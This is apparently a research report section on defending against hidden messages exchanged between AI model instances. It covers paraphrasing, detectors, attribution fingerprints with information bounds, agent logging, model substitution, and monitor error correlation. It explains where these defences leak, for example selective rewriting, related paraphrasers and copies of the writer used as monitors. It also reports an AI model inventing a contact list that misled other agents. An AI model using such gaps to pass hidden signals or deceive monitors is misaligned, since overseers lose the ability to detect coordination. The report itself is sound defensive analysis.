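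Such errors can push decisions in one direction. On 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal, aggressive paraphrasing lowered the sentinel's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy on loans that should have been rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while its accuracy on loans that should have been approved rose from 71% to 74%, because vague wording had hidden some of the bad news about the applicants. A company that checked only the overall accuracy could miss this shift toward approval. Having the paraphraser copy figures and units exactly would be safer, but it would also preserve any message hidden in the choice of figures.

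### Paraphrasing as a test

A company can also use paraphrasing to find out whether a model depends on hidden signals. If paraphrasing a model's reasoning makes its answers much worse, the exact wording may have been doing some of the work. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned this into a score. If p is the probability that the model gives its answer after its original reasoning, and p′ is the probability after a paraphrase of it, then

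score = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p).

The score is close to zero when paraphrasing makes no difference, and approaches −1 when paraphrasing makes the answer very unlikely. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in code on three kinds of puzzle, and its scores became more negative than before the training. The signal later faded, most clearly on one of the puzzles, so a company that tested only the finished model might miss it.

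The score also exaggerates small changes in confident answers. If paraphrasing lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 97%, the score is about −0.5, though the model would almost always give the same answer. It is therefore essential to compare the score with those of a normal version of the model, as Liu and colleagues did.

Anthropic has used a slower test, which *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* describes and criticises. The company fine-tunes one copy of a base model on another model's original reasoning and a second copy on paraphrases of it. Equal performance is supposed to show that hidden signals were unnecessary, but the paraphrases may have kept them, as paraphrases of the loan summaries did. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have damaged the reasoning rather than removed hidden signals. Either result is some evidence, but its strength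 depends on how well the paraphraser removes signals and preserves content, which the company would have to measure separately.

### Rewriting everything or only suspicious texts

Because rewriting has drawbacks, a company might prefer to paraphrase only the texts that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, found that this selective approach can remove nearly all the protection. They hid short messages in the word choices of 104 responses, then had a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrite the responses.

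| When the model rewrote a response | Hidden messages blocked | Innocent responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flagged it | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flagged it | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting was equally good in all three cases, but the cautious detector, which Dimgba and Williams had set to raise few false alarms, missed the messages. "Blocked" means that the receiver couldn't recover the complete message, so some information may still have leaked. The messages were also only one to four bits long, and the receiver hadn't adapted its code to the paraphraser.

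Selective rewriting looks even worse if hidden messages are rare, as they presumably are. If one response in a thousand contained a message, the company using the sensitive detector would rewrite nearly 500 innocent responses for every message it blocked, and would still miss about three messages in ten. Rewriting everything would mean about twice as many innocent rewrites per blocked message, but would miss very few messages. That seems the better choice for routine reports, where a small loss of quality does little harm.

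Adding randomness to the rewriting didn't help in this experiment. Complete messages survived 10 of 312 randomised rewrites (about 3%), compared with 1 of 104 (about 1%) when the paraphraser always chose its most likely wording. Too few messages survived to conclude that randomness made the defence worse.

A receiver that gets feedback may also adapt to the paraphraser. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that paraphrasing disrupted private signalling that pairs of agents had already established. But when they paraphrased three pairs' messages from the first exchange onward, those pairs still learned to communicate.

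## What attribution results do and do not imply for paraphrasing and monitoring

Experiments on attribution and on hidden messages both measure what survives a paraphrase, so it is tempting to use the results on attribution to predict whether hidden messages get through. The argument would run like this:

1. After a paraphrase, a classifier can often still tell which model wrote the original.
2. So a paraphrased text contains information that its reader doesn't need for the task.
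3. So hidden coordination between two instances would survive paraphrasing as well.

The evidence supports the claim about classifiers strongly for models from different companies, but only weakly for closely related models. The claim about leftover information mostly follows from the claim about classifiers, but the claim about coordination does not.

### What a surviving fingerprint shows

Someone reading a report on server costs rarely needs to know which model wrote it, so if a paraphrase still reveals the model, the paraphraser has kept more information than the task required. But it usually takes a classifier trained on labelled paraphrases to identify the model, since classifiers trained on original text did much worse. Much of the identifying information that survives is probably content that Modarres and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep, such as which points a text covers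 and in what order. An example in a report can both help identify the model and be useful to the reader, so a better paraphraser couldn't simply remove everything that reveals the source.

A fingerprint does not show that a model can coordinate, because a fingerprint is involuntary and fixed. To coordinate, a sender has to choose a message, vary the text to express it, and rely on the recipient to understand it. Suppose a model ends every report with a list of next steps, and the paraphraser keeps the list. An observer can use the list to recognise the model, but the recipient can't learn from it whether the sender has found a security flaw, because the list appears either way. To send that message, the sender would have to include the list only when it had found a flaw, and the recipient would have to know what a missing list meant. An attribution experiment measures the habit but doesn't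 test whether the model can vary it on purpose.

The recipient must also be able to use the information that survives paraphrasing. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* distinguishes the information in a text from the information that a particular reader can use. For example, an informative message in French can be useless to a reader who knows no French. Modarres and colleagues' classifier learned from about 640 labelled responses per model, but a model instance reading a colleague's report normally has no such examples.

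Fingerprints are still useful for finding features that a sender might exploit. If the order of points survives paraphrasing well enough to help identify a model, a sender that deliberately varied the order might get a message through. Measuring how much information would get through requires an experiment with a sender and a receiver. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, paraphrasing left less than 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text.

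### From accuracy to bits

Attribution results are measured in accuracy and hidden-message results in bits, which makes them hard to compare. Fano's inequality connects the two. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it arguably the most versatile and widespread tool of its kind. Statisticians normally use it to show that limited information makes some errors unavoidable, but it also shows that a low error rate requires a minimum amount of information.

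Suppose eight models are equally likely to have written a text. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of eight, so a reader starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A classifier then names a model and is wrong with probability e. To find out how much uncertainty remains, imagine that someone who knows the answer now reveals it in two stages. Learning whether the guess was right resolves, on average,

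h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. This is 1 bit if the classifier is right half the time, and close to zero if it is almost always right. When the guess is wrong, the reader still has to learn which of the other seven models wrote the text. That takes at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, and it happens a fraction e of the time. The uncertainty left after the guess is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂ 7, and the text must have supplied the rest:

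information about the source ≥ 3 − h(e) − e log₂ 7.

With k equally likely candidates, log₂ k replaces the 3 and k − 1 replaces the 7. On unaltered text, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was wrong 18.6% of the time. The two terms come to 0.69 and 0.52 bits, so each text supplied at least 1.8 of the 3 bits on average. The same calculation for their other results gives:

| Candidates and version of the text | Accuracy | Minimum information about the source |
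|---|---|---|
| Eight families, raw | 81.4% | 1.8 bits |
| Eight families, paraphrased | 71.9% | 1.4 bits |
| Eight families, paraphrased and stripped | 55.9% | 0.8 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, raw | 62.1% | 0.04 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, paraphrased | 55.8% | 0.01 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, paraphrased and stripped | 54.7% | 0.006 bits |

When the classifier's accuracy falls from 62.1% to 54.7%, the minimum information it guarantees falls by a factor of nearly seven, because close to chance that minimum shrinks with the square of the classifier's margin over 50%.

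All of these are lower bounds. A better classifier might extract more from the same texts. Fano's inequality also allows for the worst case, in which the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other candidates, and it does not account for how confident the classifier was in each guess. For example, a reader who recognised the source with certainty in 9.4% of the Llama texts and tossed a coin for the rest would also be right 54.7% of the time, but would gain 0.094 bits per text, about 15 times the minimum in the table. At the bottom of the table, a sampling error of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy either way would put the minimum anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015 bits.

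### Why these bits are not a message capacity

The capacity of a hidden channel is the most a recipient can learn, per text, about a message the sender is free to choose. In the Fano calculation, the model's identity varies from text to text, and the sender can't choose it. A recipient who already knows which model is writing learns nothing more from the model's fingerprint.

However many reports one of the eight models writes, they can reveal at most 3 bits in total about which model it is. A hidden channel that carried only 0.01 bits per report would exceed that limit after 300 reports, and its total would keep growing with each new report.

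A text can give a lot of information about which model wrote it while carrying no hidden message, and the reverse is also possible. If one model always opens with "Certainly" and another with "Sure", the first word gives 1 bit of information about the source but carries no message. If two copies of a model both write "large" for yes and "big" for no, and yes and no are equally likely for each copy, the word carries a 1-bit message but gives no information about which copy wrote it.

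There is an exception when an agent decides which model writes each text. A coordinating agent that assigns tasks to eight models could use its choice of model as a code, with each model standing for one of eight messages. The recipient would try to identify each model from its fingerprint. With a classifier as good as Modarres and colleagues', the recipient would receive at least 0.8 bits per text, even after paraphrasing and stripping. With only the two Llama models to choose from, the guaranteed minimum would be about one bit per 160 texts. This is only a theoretical possibility, and a company could prevent it by assigning the models at random or by a fixed rule.

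### When a classifier can't tell two models apart

Two models may be able to exchange hidden messages even if no classifier can tell their outputs apart. Identical instances are the clearest example. Their texts carry no information about which instance wrote them, but both instances learned the same associations between wording and meaning. A code needs the same key at both ends, and identical weights are about as close to a shared key as two programs can get. The most closely related models are therefore the hardest to tell apart and, if anything, the best placed to decode each other's messages.

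The closest evidence that related models can pick up signals that unrelated models miss comes from research on subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another OpenAI model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or mentioned the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

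The copy trained on a dolphin-loving model's paraphrases named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls. For dolphins, it was still 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins and the dolphin-loving model paraphrased them faithfully. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the basic result in Llama 3.1 8B with a preference for tigers, so the effect isn't limited to one OpenAI model.

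These results come from training, as in other subliminal learning, so they don't show two running instances exchanging messages. Gisler and colleagues tested only students that were copies of the paraphraser, so their results don't show whether an unrelated student would have been affected. Still, training on the paraphrases changed copies of the model that wrote them, even though the models used to check the paraphrases detected no problem.

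Gisler and colleagues' results complicate the earlier finding by Schrodi and colleagues that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses subliminal learning, because in Gisler and colleagues' experiment the trait came from the paraphraser. Paraphrasing may disrupt traces the original writer left in a text, but the paraphraser can also add its own.

### When a monitor needs to know the source

A monitor can often judge a text without knowing which model wrote it. A message telling another agent to delete an audit log is a problem whichever model produced it. The source matters afterwards, when someone has to decide which agent to stop and which of its earlier outputs to check.

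If a company runs the models itself, its own records should answer that question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving agents persistent identifiers and logging every action, message and intermediate output under them. These identifiers distinguish otherwise identical instances, which no analysis of style could do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) had already proposed identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session.

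Companies whose agents deal with each other need records that an outsider can check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log in which each entry names the agent and the model behind an action. The company signs each entry cryptographically and includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so that later tampering can be detected. An agent can't plausibly deny an action in the log unless someone has stolen the signing key. Common standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft concept paper on the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues.

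*AI Identity* (2026) points out that a record of where an agent came from can't prove why it acted as it did. Reid and colleagues add that some harms have no single culprit because they arise from many actions that were each reasonable.

Logs can also be wrong, for instance when several agents share one account, and style could then serve as a cross-check. If a log lists Claude as the author of 500 messages and a good classifier attributes most of them to Qwen, someone should investigate. This check could detect that one model had replaced another, but not that two instances of the same model had been swapped.

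Attribution from text matters most when there is no trustworthy record of the source, for example when an agent has downloaded a file of unknown origin. A classifier can help if the true source is among its candidates, but nobody can guarantee that it is.

Another case is silent substitution, in which a company pays for one model and the provider answers with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could randomly mix real and substitute answers to make the swap harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for such mixtures. It needs the advertised model's weights, so it suits open models. The tester sends 200 prompts and measures how unlikely each answer is under the advertised model. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift these measurements together, so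 the test first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still far too unlikely and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost always detected a model from another family. The hardest substitute to detect was an older release of the same Qwen model, which the test caught 33% to 69% of the time when one provider served it. When the answers came from the developer's own platform, the detection rate was 42% with short answers and zero with longer ones at default settings, and sending 400 prompts didn't help with the longer ones. An older release is also a plausible choice for a provider that wants to save money without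 customers noticing.

The remaining case is an unauthorised copy. A stolen copy with the original weights writes exactly like the original, so its texts can suggest which model is running but can't show that the copy is stolen. Proving theft requires evidence about where authorised copies run. A copy made by distillation may not write like its source. Modarres and colleagues' classifier separated three distilled models from their source models with 74% to nearly 100% accuracy, so a mismatch in style doesn't rule out copying. An owner can get better evidence by training the model in advance to give a secret response to a secret prompt, then trying that prompt on the suspected copy.

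### Whether a monitor from another family makes different mistakes

A company that already knows which model wrote each text can use that knowledge to choose a monitor. The usual advice is to pick a monitor from another model family, on the assumption that it will make different mistakes. Research since 2025 only partly supports this advice.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Among the 349 models, a shared developer raised the agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture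 by 7.6. Among the 71, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers found no public statement linking the two.

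Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even when those models came from a different family and after adjusting for accuracy. Excluding models from the judge's own family therefore doesn't remove all of its bias towards similar models.

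For a monitor, the costly event is that both models accept something false, because then neither raises an objection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the probability of this into two parts. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

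They measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

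To see why the gain is so small, suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and replacing one model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate monitor from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

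In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The pairings that helped most combined a model that tended not to commit to an answer with a decisive one. The experiment compared only a handful of arrangements, so these results are suggestive at best.

By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked agents' work against a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Low overlap is partly to be expected when models make few errors, so these figures alone don't show that the errors are nearly independent. If two checkers each erred independently on 20% of items, both would be wrong on about 11% of the items that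 either got wrong.

The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a checker of the same size from another family detected errors on multiple-choice questions as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker was better, presumably because it had learned facts that the first model had not.

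Using models from different companies also didn't prevent a well-known failure that Reid and colleagues describe. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while working with other agents in a public experiment. A Claude model created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents, from more than one company, spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

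A company should therefore measure how often a proposed monitor misses the writer's mistakes, using examples with known answers, and give model family little weight when choosing a monitor. However, none of these experiments involved hidden codes, and the case for a monitor from a different lineage is stronger there. A monitor with the same weights as the writer shares its conventions and could take part in the coordination. It might still be useful as an additional monitor, since it may decode messages that others can't, but the company should not treat its failure to flag anything as evidence that nothing is hidden.

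### Choosing the paraphraser and keeping the original

The paraphraser should also come from another lineage, so that it doesn't recognise a code and reproduce it. Roger and Greenblatt's results suggest that a related paraphraser doesn't always fail, since both their paraphraser and the models whose text it rewrote came from OpenAI. But in those tests, the researchers' own programs hid the information. A code based on associations the models had learned in training would be more likely to survive paraphrasing by a related model.

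Gisler and colleagues' results also matter if a company later trains a model on the paraphrased texts, because the paraphraser's traits could pass to that model if the two are related. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model generated the training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, since inspecting the text may reveal nothing.

Brand names are a poor guide to lineage, because one company may have trained its model on another's outputs. A company that has the weights of both models can check for shared descent with tests like Tong and colleagues', but these detect shared initial weights and could miss a link through distillation alone.

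Paraphrasing also makes attribution harder. The fall from at least 1.8 bits to at least 1.4 suggests that it removes some of the evidence about which model wrote a text, and it can replace the writer's style with the paraphraser's. Reid and colleagues recommend paraphrasing at the points where agents pass messages, but warn that it will block many hidden signals, not all. A company can paraphrase messages without losing evidence if it sends the paraphrase to the receiving instance and the original to the monitor, and logs both.

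The receiving instance must then have no access to the original. If it can open the log or ask the monitor about the exact wording, paraphrasing gives no protection. The monitor also reads the original, so any message hidden in it reaches the monitor intact. This is another reason not to use a copy of the writer as the monitor.
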